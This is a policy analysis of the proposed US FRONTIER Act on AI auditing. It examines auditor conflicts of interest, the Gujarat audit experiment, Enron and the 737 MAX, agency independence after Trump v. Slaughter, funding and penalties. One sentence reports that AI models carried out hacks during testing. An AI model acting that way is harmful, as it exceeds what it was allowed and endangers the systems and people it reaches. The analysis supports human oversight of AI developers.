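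Even the cruder rule, the ban on pay tied to results, doesn't extend to IVOs. The section on them leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. This is odd, because an IVO has more room for judgment than a compliance auditor, and its verdict matters more to the company. Congress could close the gap by repeating the one-sentence ban in the IVO section.

A company can also get a lenient auditor without anyone being dishonest. Each IVO proposes its own tests, so Cedar could hire the licensed firm whose methods happened to be easiest on it. Fathom expects competition to improve the methods. That might happen if developers wanted the most rigorous assessment available, but if they want easy audits, competition will reward lenient methods.

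### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain heavily polluting plants had been filing outside audits since 1996. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment there that changed who hired and paid the auditors.

Researchers worked with the state pollution regulator and 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to J-PAL, a research centre at MIT that runs randomised trials of public policy. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left the other 240 in the old one. The table compares both systems with the FRONTIER Act's plan for IVOs.

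| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A common pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit | The developer |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Nobody | Independent agencies, which measured 20% of readings again | The Under Secretary, who may order a repeat assessment |

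In the second year, auditors in the new system also earned a bonus for accurate reporting. The researchers judged accuracy by sending other technicians to the same plants soon afterwards, with the same equipment and procedures.

Under the old system, auditors commonly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust from chimneys), while the independent checks found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, according to Nicholas Ryan, one of the four economists, in J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

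J-PAL's *Mejorando las Regulaciones de Polución Industrial en India* reports that plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if pollution followed a bell curve. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties, such as closure, for readings far above the limit. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its regular audit rules, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

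The trial is strong evidence that the old arrangement produced false reports and that a different one can reduce them. But the new system changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so the trial doesn't show which change mattered most. A bill that copied only the random draw might reduce false reports much less.

The checks probably mattered a good deal. If every reading has an independent one-in-five chance of being measured again, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of being caught on at least one. The FRONTIER Act has no check this routine. It doesn't require the Under Secretary to sample reports at random, or require that a different IVO carry out a repeat assessment.

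An AI auditor would also be harder to check. Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get nearly the same number, but two assessors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether Cedar's safeguards are adequate. Repeat tests could show that an IVO had invented or botched its results, but they would be much less useful for catching one that resolved every doubt in its client's favor.

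### Getting and losing a licence

An organisation that wants to become an IVO would have to submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would set out the tests and measures the organisation will use to judge a developer, how it will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The plan would also name any subcontractors and describe the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

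The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it had shown its independence from the AI industry, and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". No applicant could literally meet the second condition, because an auditor can recommend better filters but can't install them. In practice, the Under Secretary would presumably ask whether the plan was likely to find serious problems. Panels of experts on particular risks, such as biological weapons, could advise on each decision.

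"Independence from the industry" will be hard to define. An assessor who used to work for an AI company may still own shares in it. A nonprofit that refuses corporate money can depend on a donor who has invested in an AI company. The bill requires IVOs to report their funding and audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts, but lets the Under Secretary decide how close a connection to allow.

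The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding that:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO had departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
- a change had compromised its independence from the industry
- models it verified were not reaching acceptable levels of risk mitigation, or had failed to in the past
- advances in technology had made its methods obsolete
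- it had failed to meet its other obligations

An IVO can keep its licence after a model proves unsafe only if it had identified the failure in a report and recommended an adequate correction, and the model was unsafe because the developer didn't make that correction, not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work. This protects auditors whose clients ignore good advice, and it gives every IVO a reason to put its criticisms in writing, which helps counter the incentive to keep clients happy.

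The exception works badly for an auditor that discovers its own mistake. Suppose the IVO approves Cedar's biology filters in September and learns in October that a simple trick had defeated them all along. The IVO must report this within seven days. Because the error was the IVO's and not Cedar's, the exception wouldn't apply, and on a literal reading the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence.

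If Cedar is the IVO's only client, the licence is worth $40 million, and the IVO would lose all of it by admitting the mistake. If it kept quiet and had a one-in-five chance of being found out, it would lose $8 million on average. Congress could remove much of the temptation to keep quiet by letting an IVO keep its licence after an honest error, provided that it reported the error promptly, hadn't been reckless and didn't keep making such errors.

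### Who can sue an auditor

A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in any model it had assessed, with one exception. If its "willful misconduct" caused death or serious injury, the victims or their representatives could sue. People who lost only property couldn't sue the IVO, even if a cyberattack had cost them billions. The immunity protects the IVO, so they could still try to sue the developer.

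The exception is very narrow. The U.S. House bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that shields the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, someone must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing they had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit. A victim would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. The victim also couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal of the case and the court had ruled on any such request.

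There is a decent argument for giving auditors some immunity. A single lawsuit over a pandemic could bankrupt any auditing firm, so without protection few firms might apply, and insurers might refuse to cover those that did. The right to sue would also deter less than it seems to for the largest disasters, because a firm worth $50 million can lose no more than $50 million, whether the damage is $1 billion or $10 trillion.

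The argument is weaker for smaller disasters, because insurance could pay a substantial part of the loss from, say, a $1 billion cyberattack. An insurer with its own money at risk would have good reason to check how carefully the IVO worked. Because the bill removes the lawsuits, insurers lose that reason. Congress could instead have capped an IVO's liability and required it to carry insurance up to the cap.

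Revocation and immunity are in tension. An IVO could lose its licence for an honest mistake, yet owe nothing to the victims of a grossly careless one. Revoking the licence would not let those victims sue, because the immunity depends on whether the IVO was licensed when it made the assessment. The two rules can still work together if the threat of losing a licence is enough to keep auditors careful without lawsuits, which requires an Under Secretary who is willing to revoke one.

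If the country had only three IVOs, revoking one licence could leave two or three of the largest AI companies without an assessor, and there might be nobody ready to take over. The bill makes revocation compulsory only after the Under Secretary makes one of the listed findings, so an official who wanted to avoid the disruption could delay the finding.

The bill prohibits an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting anything important in a report, but the same section provides fines only for developers. An IVO could still be punished for deliberately lying to a federal official, which is already a crime. A careless IVO would risk little beyond its licence and its reputation. The firm that conducts a compliance audit gets no immunity under the bill, although its job is more mechanical.

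### The accountants who audited Enron

American companies have hired and paid their own financial auditors for generations, and regulators have worried about it for nearly as long. PCAOB's *Furthering Our Special Relationship* describes an early case in which the person committing fraud had also set the scope of the audit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that auditors chosen by management were not always as independent as investors needed, and recommended that a committee of outside directors nominate the auditor instead.

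Enron, an energy company that hid its debts in many partnerships, collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron the previous year, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. An accountant who challenged Enron's books would have put both kinds of income at risk. Andersen also destroyed documents about Enron, and the criminal case that followed put the firm out of business, although the Supreme Court later overturned its conviction.

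Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, partly because auditors had failed as gatekeepers, according to the SEC's *Modernizing Audit Firm Quality Control Standards*. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register and inspect accounting firms. It also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, and required the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years.

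The FRONTIER Act includes the licence but omits most of the other safeguards. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations added them, Cedar's IVO could sell consulting services to Cedar, keep the same lead assessor indefinitely, and answer to the executives whose work it was judging. Requiring Cedar's independent directors to hire the IVO would cost very little.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the audited company still pays its auditor. The watchdog group POGO argues in *Accounting’s Big Lie* that auditors therefore still have "a fundamental conflict of interest". In 2021 an SEC advisory committee heard a proposal to change how auditors are paid. The profession replied that audit quality had never been stronger, as Ho reported in *Saying Audit Quality Is Stronger than Ever*. But in 2023 PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed.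 Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Inspections are also limited to the auditors the law covers. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, used an accounting firm with one active accountant. Congress gave the PCAOB power to inspect brokerage firms' auditors only in 2010, after that fraud, as InvestmentNews' *Independence of auditors critical when easing broker regulations* recounts.

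### The engineers who certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying a new aircraft to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays them. It does this because it doesn't have enough engineers and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better. The reasons for using IVOs are similar.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software, known as MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, the House transportation committee investigated how the FAA had approved the aircraft. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence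 that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

An IVO would be more independent than these engineers, since its assessors wouldn't work for the developer. It would also send its reports to the government and the company at the same time, so executives couldn't hold back a bad finding. But the FAA relied on the manufacturer so heavily that its own staff did not fully understand MCAS. The Under Secretary's office could likewise end up relying on reassuring reports that none of its staff are able to question.

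In December 2020 Congress let the FAA approve or reject the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for a manufacturer's managers to interfere with their work. The FRONTIER Act has the Under Secretary review the qualifications of an IVO's assessors as part of the IVO's plan, but gives no similar power to approve or reject the person who leads the assessment at a particular company.

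### Letting the government assign evaluators

The November revisions would let the government assign evaluators and would guarantee those evaluators access to the companies. Trahan published the revisions as a section-by-section summary, with the full text of the bill to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

The guarantee of access is the smaller change, because the July bill already gives IVOs a right of access. Assignment matters much more, because if Cedar can't replace an evaluator who fails it, an honest report no longer costs $10 million.

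The effect of a government power to assign evaluators depends on how officials use it. If they assign evaluators only after a scandal, companies will choose their own the rest of the time, though the threat of an assigned evaluator might make them choose more carefully. A company that can't pick its evaluator might still pressure it by disputing every invoice. Gujarat avoided this by paying auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, and Congress could fund a similar pool with a levy on each very large developer.

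An official who can assign evaluators can also misuse that power by sending a friendly one to a favoured company and a hostile one to a critic of the administration. The danger is greater if the President can dismiss the official at will. A random draw among qualified IVOs would guard against both abuses. But the draw would be from only a few firms, some of which will lack the right expertise or have a conflict of interest. A new team may also need months to learn a company's systems, so assigning each evaluator for a fixed term of perhaps three years would limit the disruption.

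### Supporters, critics and Virginia's law

Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act in July but wanted the government to have more ways to make a company fix a weakness before a catastrophe is imminent. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. It wanted some of the auditing provisions clarified, and state laws left in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The omission also affects auditors, who often learn where to look from a worried employee and may need protection themselves after reporting that a boss softened a finding. The June draft had protected employees and independent contractors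 from retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares independent verification to a crash test and the companies' present practice to "grading their own homework". The crash test comparison is a little generous to the bill, because every car in a crash test hits the same barrier at the same speed, while IVOs would design their own tests. A pass from one IVO might therefore mean less than a pass from another. The Under Secretary could reduce the difference by requiring every IVO to run a minimum set of tests.

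Virginia's law on IVOs only orders a study. One of the original bills would have had the state's information technology agency license them, according to VPAP's *VITA; artificial intelligence, framework, independent verification organizations* (2026). The final version passed the two chambers 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, and Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it in April, as Fathom (2026) announced. Fathom took the votes as a sign of growing agreement, though a study is easier to vote for than a licensing system.

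The law, printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires the legislature's technology commission to examine whether anyone can measure AI's risks, what standards exist and what a verification system would cost. If the commission favours such a system, it must also consider whether a state agency could license the auditors. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. The study covers personal injury and property damage from any AI model or application used in Virginia, including ordinary products such as chatbots, which the FRONTIER Act's assessments would mostly not cover.

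### How many auditors there are

The United States has no federally licensed IVOs because no law yet provides for licensing them. Judging by published work, perhaps five to ten private organisations could carry out a substantial part of an adequacy assessment today. They include METR; Apollo Research, which looks for deception; SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks; and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity. Probably none of them could yet cover every risk in the bill at a company of Cedar's size every six months without help.

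The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole, so a few small groups could combine under one licence. Large accounting firms could hire technical staff and conduct compliance audits, which are closer to their existing work. But if seven companies reached the top tier and each needed a team of 20 qualified assessors, the country would need 140, and the AI companies would be trying to hire the same people. The six companies that signed the White House accord will also need outside auditors.

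The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to report every year on this market. GAO would count the licensed IVOs, judge whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to new ones, and assess how independent they were from the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace* sees this as a sign that Congress remembers the lessons from finance. But GAO would study the market as a whole, whereas PCAOB inspectors review the files of individual audits.

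GAO's first report would also come too early to reveal much about independence. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first IVO able to take on a client got its licence on 31 December, Cedar would have until the end of 2028 to hire an IVO, ten months after the report. A single licence would start the hiring period for every very large developer, even if that IVO could serve only one of them. If no qualified organisation applied, or the Under Secretary never licensed one, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin.

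## Where the body would sit and how independent it could be

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body in 2023, but most later bills put the work inside a government department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could probably dismiss the Under Secretary the same day for a decision that angered the President, such as revoking an auditor's licence or acting on a damaging report about a powerful company. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the usual way of protecting a regulator from the President.

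### What makes an agency independent

Most independent agencies, such as the FTC, have several commissioners who run the agency by majority vote. They usually serve staggered, fixed terms, and no party may hold more than a bare majority of the seats. The President appoints commissioners with the Senate's consent but, under the FTC's statute, could dismiss one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

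The other features depend heavily on this protection from dismissal. Suppose a commission has five members, one term ends each year, and a new President's opponents hold three of the seats. If the President can only fill seats as they fall vacant, winning a majority could take up to three years. A President who can dismiss commissioners at will could get a majority in a day by firing two opponents, which would leave two allies and one opponent.

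An office inside a department has no such protection. Its head answers to a secretary, who answers to the President. The secretary can usually overrule the office, decide how much money to request for it, and reassign its staff. But the office can act faster than a commission, and voters know whom to blame for its mistakes.

Some agencies also have their own source of money, so Congress can't use the yearly budget to cut their funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gets its money from the Federal Reserve, which the Supreme Court upheld as constitutional in 2024. But this does little to protect an agency from the President. In February 2025 the CFPB's acting director, whom President Trump had put in charge, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next instalment.

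### Where the proposals would put it

| Proposal | Home | Who would lead it | Protection from the President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | A new independent body | Not specified | Intended, but not spelled out |
| Digital Platform Commission Act (2022, 2023) | A new commission | Five commissioners confirmed by the Senate | Fixed terms and party balance |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy Department | The Energy Secretary | None |
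| House bill on CAISI (June 2026) | Commerce Department | A director the Commerce Secretary appoints | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Commerce Department | An Under Secretary the Commerce Secretary appoints | None |
| November revisions (2026) | Commerce Department | An assistant secretary confirmed by the Senate | Senate approval at the start only |

Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, proposed the full commission in this table. His bill dealt mainly with large online platforms, but the 2023 version extended the definition of a platform to companies whose content comes mainly from algorithms. Such a commission could have come to regulate AI companies, though Bennet did not design it to audit frontier models.

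By 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal had settled for a programme inside the Energy Department. Biometric Update reported Blumenthal as saying it would have "a federal entity" watching for threats, but this time he did not promise an independent one. The sponsors left the permanent arrangement open. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Energy Secretary's report to Congress would have to include proposals for an agency's structure.

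Obernolte's House bill on CAISI would mainly protect the office from being abolished. The Commerce Department renamed the office in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), and a secretary could also abolish an office that exists only by a secretary's decision. The bill would write the office into law and authorise its funding. The House science committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An earlier text from the House Science Committee (2026) calls the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The committee's 22 June version would require the Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary, to appoint a suitably experienced director within three months. Neither official would need to consult the Senate.

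The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary far more power than CAISI has, but no more security. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the President appoints and the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. The post suggests that this exception is left over from the June draft, which gave most of these duties to a CAISI director appointed by the Secretary. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI.

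A company might challenge the appointment in court because the Constitution requires Senate confirmation for senior officials who answer only to the President. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed the health secretary to appoint the members of a task force partly because the secretary could dismiss them at will and review their decisions. By that reasoning, the Under Secretary's appointment is most likely to survive a challenge if the official has no independence from the Commerce Secretary.

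The November revisions would avoid this problem by creating an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Senators could question the nominee about conflicts of interest, ask for commitments in public, and reject someone unqualified. Once confirmed, the assistant secretary could still lose the job for displeasing the President.

### Commerce, Energy or a security agency

Commerce already has CAISI, and its export control officials have experience with AI companies. But the department's main job is to help American business grow and sell abroad, which may conflict with ordering a leading exporter to fix its safeguards. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Much of the rest of the commission later became part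 of the Energy Department.

That history is a reason for some caution about the Energy Department too, since it promotes research and uses advanced AI in its own laboratories. Its strengths are classified facilities and scientists who understand weapons. Congress could divide the work among departments. Cybersecurity Dive describes a House proposal for NIST and the Energy Department to build AI security testbeds together, with help from federal laboratories and private companies.

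Senators have suggested other arrangements. In a July text (U.S. Senate, 2026), Warner proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and testing of frontier models before public release. The text defines those models by how well they perform dangerous tasks, or could after modification, so someone would have to test a model to know whether the law covered it. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, set out principles that envision a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

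Security agencies are also gaining influence. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) treats the American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, as part of a wider turn towards national security. The National Security Agency's role under President Trump's June order is another sign of this.

A security agency can test a model against secret intelligence about how enemies attack computer networks, but it would be a poor place to put the whole oversight body. An auditor of facial recognition has to publish error rates and hear from people whom police wrongly arrested, and state attorneys general would find it hard to use classified findings in court. A security agency may also want to exploit model flaws that a safety regulator would want the developer to fix.

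### How the President gained the power to dismiss

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a Republican member of the FTC, without citing any of the statute's grounds for removal. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not have to answer to the President.

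Congress relied on that decision for 90 years, but the Court narrowed it. In *Seila Law* (2020), it held that Congress could not protect the CFPB's single director from dismissal. The ruling left protections for members of multi-member commissions in place, but in March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The ABA Journal described the firings as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists.

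On 29 June 2026, six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the firing of FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so officials who exercise it must be removable at will. The FTC exercises it by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in its own proceedings, and suing in federal court.

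Roberts also defended the result by arguing that voters should know whom to blame when a regulator does badly and be able to vote that person out. The majority added that independent agencies often just answer to Congress instead of the President.

Humphrey's career gives this argument some support. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch recalls that Humphrey got the job after a failed run for the Senate. He had close ties to Northwest lumber companies, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. Protection from dismissal would have kept him in office even if he had favoured those companies. An AI commissioner with the same protection and friends at a developer would be just as hard to remove.

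Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the historical record was much less clear and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. A President who negotiates with the leading AI companies, as Trump did over the September accord, could use an AI regulator to reward or punish them. A commissioner with secure tenure could refuse to take part.

### The exceptions

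On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in her post while she challenges her dismissal. According to DLA Piper (2026), the vote in *Trump v. Cook* was five to four, and the majority thought the government was unlikely to win because the Federal Reserve belongs to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in dissent that this was "in serious tension" with the *Slaughter* decision, as Talking Points Memo reported.

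An AI commission could not easily use this exception because nothing in the country's early history resembles an AI regulator. The Court tied the exception to the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control.

The more promising exception covers bodies that investigate and inform Congress. In Part III-B of the *Slaughter* opinion, which Justice Clarence Thomas did not join, the other five members of the majority noted that earlier justices had treated such work as an aid to Congress's lawmaking. The three dissenters would have allowed Congress more freedom. A body that did only this work might therefore keep its protection from dismissal.

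Applied to the jobs in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, the ruling seems to work out like this:

| Job | Could Congress protect the officials from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Write binding safety rules | No |
| Grant and revoke licences | Almost certainly not |
| Sue or fine companies | No |
| Compel an audit and report to Congress | Unclear |
| Study AI's economic effects and report to Congress | Probably |

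Compulsory audits are the hard case. The opinion's discussion of exceptions mentions investigative work favourably, but an earlier passage describes investigation as "quintessentially executive". The opinion also says that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties. An auditor who orders Cedar, the invented company in the top tier, to hand over its records seems to be doing much the same thing. But congressional committees also demand records from private companies, and they are not considered part of the executive branch for doing so.

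### What a new commission could still have

Congress could separate auditing from enforcement. A board would examine Cedar, publish its findings and report to Congress, and the President couldn't fire its members for what they reported. A Commerce Department official would then decide whether to act on the findings, which the President would be free to ignore.

If Cedar refused to open its records, the board couldn't sue, because the Supreme Court treats suing on the government's behalf as executive power. It would have to ask the Justice Department, which answers to the President, or persuade a congressional committee to issue a subpoena. Giving the work to the Government Accountability Office would raise the same problem. Only Congress can remove the office's head, who serves a 15-year term, and the Court held in 1986 that this removal power bars him from carrying out the laws.

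The main options left for a commission that also enforces the rules are procedural. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests several, including Senate confirmation, a quorum (a minimum number of members present) and a supermajority for decisions. If a commission had three members from the President's party and two from the other, a rule requiring four votes would mean that every decision needed the support of at least one minority member.

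These rules can stop a President from using the commission, but they can't make it act. If the President fired both minority members, the remaining three couldn't reach four votes. They then couldn't block a model under the FRONTIER Act's approach, or approve one under a licensing law. A President who wanted to protect developers would therefore have much less reason to disable a licensing body.

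Congress could reduce the damage by requiring staff, by statute, to audit each very large developer every year, publish the results by a fixed date, and send unredacted copies to named congressional committees, all without a vote of the commissioners. The commission would then need four votes to excuse a company from an audit. The President could still replace the people in charge of the staff, but a missed audit would at least be a visible breach of the law.

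The law on lower-ranking officials is unsettled. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* did not decide whether the President can directly dismiss an official appointed by a department head, or whether Congress can protect that official from dismissal. The decision may also affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants, so courts might also strike down a rule protecting the staff who run the audits.

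Drafters also have to consider what happens if a court strikes out a protection against dismissal. In earlier cases, the U.S. Supreme Court removed the invalid limit on dismissal and left the agency's powers in place. A commission that Congress allowed to grant licences because it was independent could therefore come under the President's control and keep that power. Gorsuch points out that Congress might then need a veto-proof majority to take such powers back. It would be safer for the bill to give the commission only the powers Congress would trust a hostile President to hold, or to state that particular powers lapse if the protection is struck out.

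### Money and pay

An oversight body with too little money will depend on companies for its facts, even if its head's job is secure. In 2024 Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million to set up what is now CAISI. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the June 2026 draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the office pay technical experts more than the ordinary civil service scale. The FRONTIER Act has neither provision.

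Congress must still appropriate any authorised money each year, but $100 million would be enough for a serious office. If half went on computing, secure buildings and administration, the rest would employ 125 technical staff at $400,000 a year each in pay and benefits. That is close to the 140 assessors who might be needed to audit seven very large developers, and the government's staff would only have to check the auditors' work.

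A levy could raise the same sum without yearly appropriations. Splitting $100 million equally among seven very large developers would cost each about $14 million a year. A company that barely reaches the top tier spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the levy would add about 0.4% to that spending. Bank regulators already charge the banks they supervise. The law should set the amount by formula, so that a company can't bargain over it with its regulator.

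The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary charge large developers only for the cost of the register. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes CAISI as short of resources and talent, and notes the recent departures of Chris Fall and of Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. The post argues that a new office is unlikely to do better, particularly if it had 180 days to write all its rules. That seems reasonable, because someone has to recruit the Under Secretary, who then has to recruit a staff, before anyone can judge whether an auditor's plan for testing biological risks is any good.

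Higher pay would help, and Congress already allows it at the SEC and the bank regulators. The government probably can't match an AI company's offer, but some researchers would accept $300,000 for public service when they could earn $700,000 elsewhere. Fewer would accept $190,000, especially if strict rules on their next job made it hard to return to industry.

### The revolving door

The Minerals Management Service, a federal agency that oversaw offshore oil drilling, shows what weak rules can allow. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that one of the agency's inspectors had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it, and had found no violations. The government broke up the agency, which had also collected royalties from the companies it regulated.

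Federal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect a company they own shares in or are negotiating to join. After leaving, they may not represent anyone before the government in a specific case they handled, and senior officials generally may not lobby their old agency for a year. But these rules don't stop officials from taking a job at a company they oversaw. An AI regulator who had spent months inside Cedar, and had not yet discussed a job there, could approve the company's auditor and start job talks three days later.

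Under a stricter rule for bank examiners, a senior examiner who has led the supervision of a bank can't work for that bank for a year after leaving the agency. A similar rule would suit the AI industry well, because a researcher who had overseen Cedar could still join one of its competitors. A five-year ban on joining any AI company would go too far, because it would cost that researcher $2 million if the industry paid $600,000 a year and other work paid $200,000.

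Shares cause a different problem, because many experienced researchers own part of a private AI company and may not be able to sell. An official with Cedar shares would have to stay out of decisions about Cedar, and perhaps about its rivals too, since an order against a rival could raise the value of those shares. Because there are only a handful of leading companies, this could keep the official from doing most of the job. Congress could let recruits transfer their shares to a trustee who must sell them at the first opportunity, but the recruits would still have to stay out of these cases until the sale.

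The FRONTIER Act requires conflict-of-interest rules for private auditors, but the Office of Representative Trahan lists no equivalent for the officials who license them. The earlier 2023 framework was better on this point, since Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strong rules for the body's own staff.

### The case for using existing agencies

Congress could give existing agencies more power instead of creating a new body. The FDA already reviews medical devices that use AI, bank regulators examine how lenders make decisions, and the FTC punished Rite Aid under a general consumer law. These agencies already have lawyers, inspectors and expertise in their fields. At a House hearing in December 2026, Democrats called for new rules after AI models carried out hacks during testing, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws, according to Johnson (2026), in *House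 Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

This argument is strong for high-risk systems. A bank regulator can judge a lending algorithm alongside the rest of a bank's business, while a general AI office would first have to learn banking. Hiring software and medical software have little in common beyond the techniques used to build them. The argument applies less well to facial recognition because no single federal agency oversees the police, shops and immigration officers who use it.

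The argument is weaker for frontier models, because existing agencies have few powers over a model before it causes harm. An earlier bill in Congress to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office cited testimony that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to national security risks from these models. More vigorous enforcement can't fix that, because no agency can enforce a duty to undergo an adequacy assessment until Congress creates that duty.

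Dividing the work also makes it harder to see who is responsible. The June order gave duties to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Defense Department, among others, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs a White House task force on the same subject. Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Clayton and the White House science adviser asking for a more comprehensive approach, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. A developer could get overlapping requests from several of these offices, and each office could assume that another had checked the safeguards.

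*Slaughter* strengthens the case for using existing agencies, because a new commission with enforcement powers would no longer be much more independent than an office in Commerce. A new body could still offer concentrated expertise and a clear duty to audit, but Congress could get most of that by expanding CAISI. Companies now cooperate with CAISI partly because it can't punish them, and they may share less with an office that can. Keeping CAISI's testers separate from the officials who enforce the law would help, provided the testers had to pass on evidence of serious danger.

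## Powers to fine, correct and stop

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could fine Cedar, the hypothetical top-tier company, for filing a report late, and could shut down its model if a catastrophe were imminent, but it could do little in between. For example, if an auditor found Cedar's safeguards inadequate but saw no imminent danger, no official would clearly have the power to order better ones.

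### Publicity and fines

The mildest penalty is the bad publicity a company could get from its published reports and audits. Publicity may have helped improve facial analysis systems, where the companies that researchers named had improved by the next test. It will probably do less to reduce catastrophic risks, because a customer who wants help with spreadsheets loses nothing by buying from a company with weak biology filters.

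The U.S. House of Representatives text sets a maximum fine of $1 million for most violations, and each day counts as a new violation. The U.S. Attorney General would have to sue to collect the fine, and state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the companies' reports could sue too.

Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*). That is roughly $137 million a day, so a $1 million fine would equal about 0.7% of one day's revenue.

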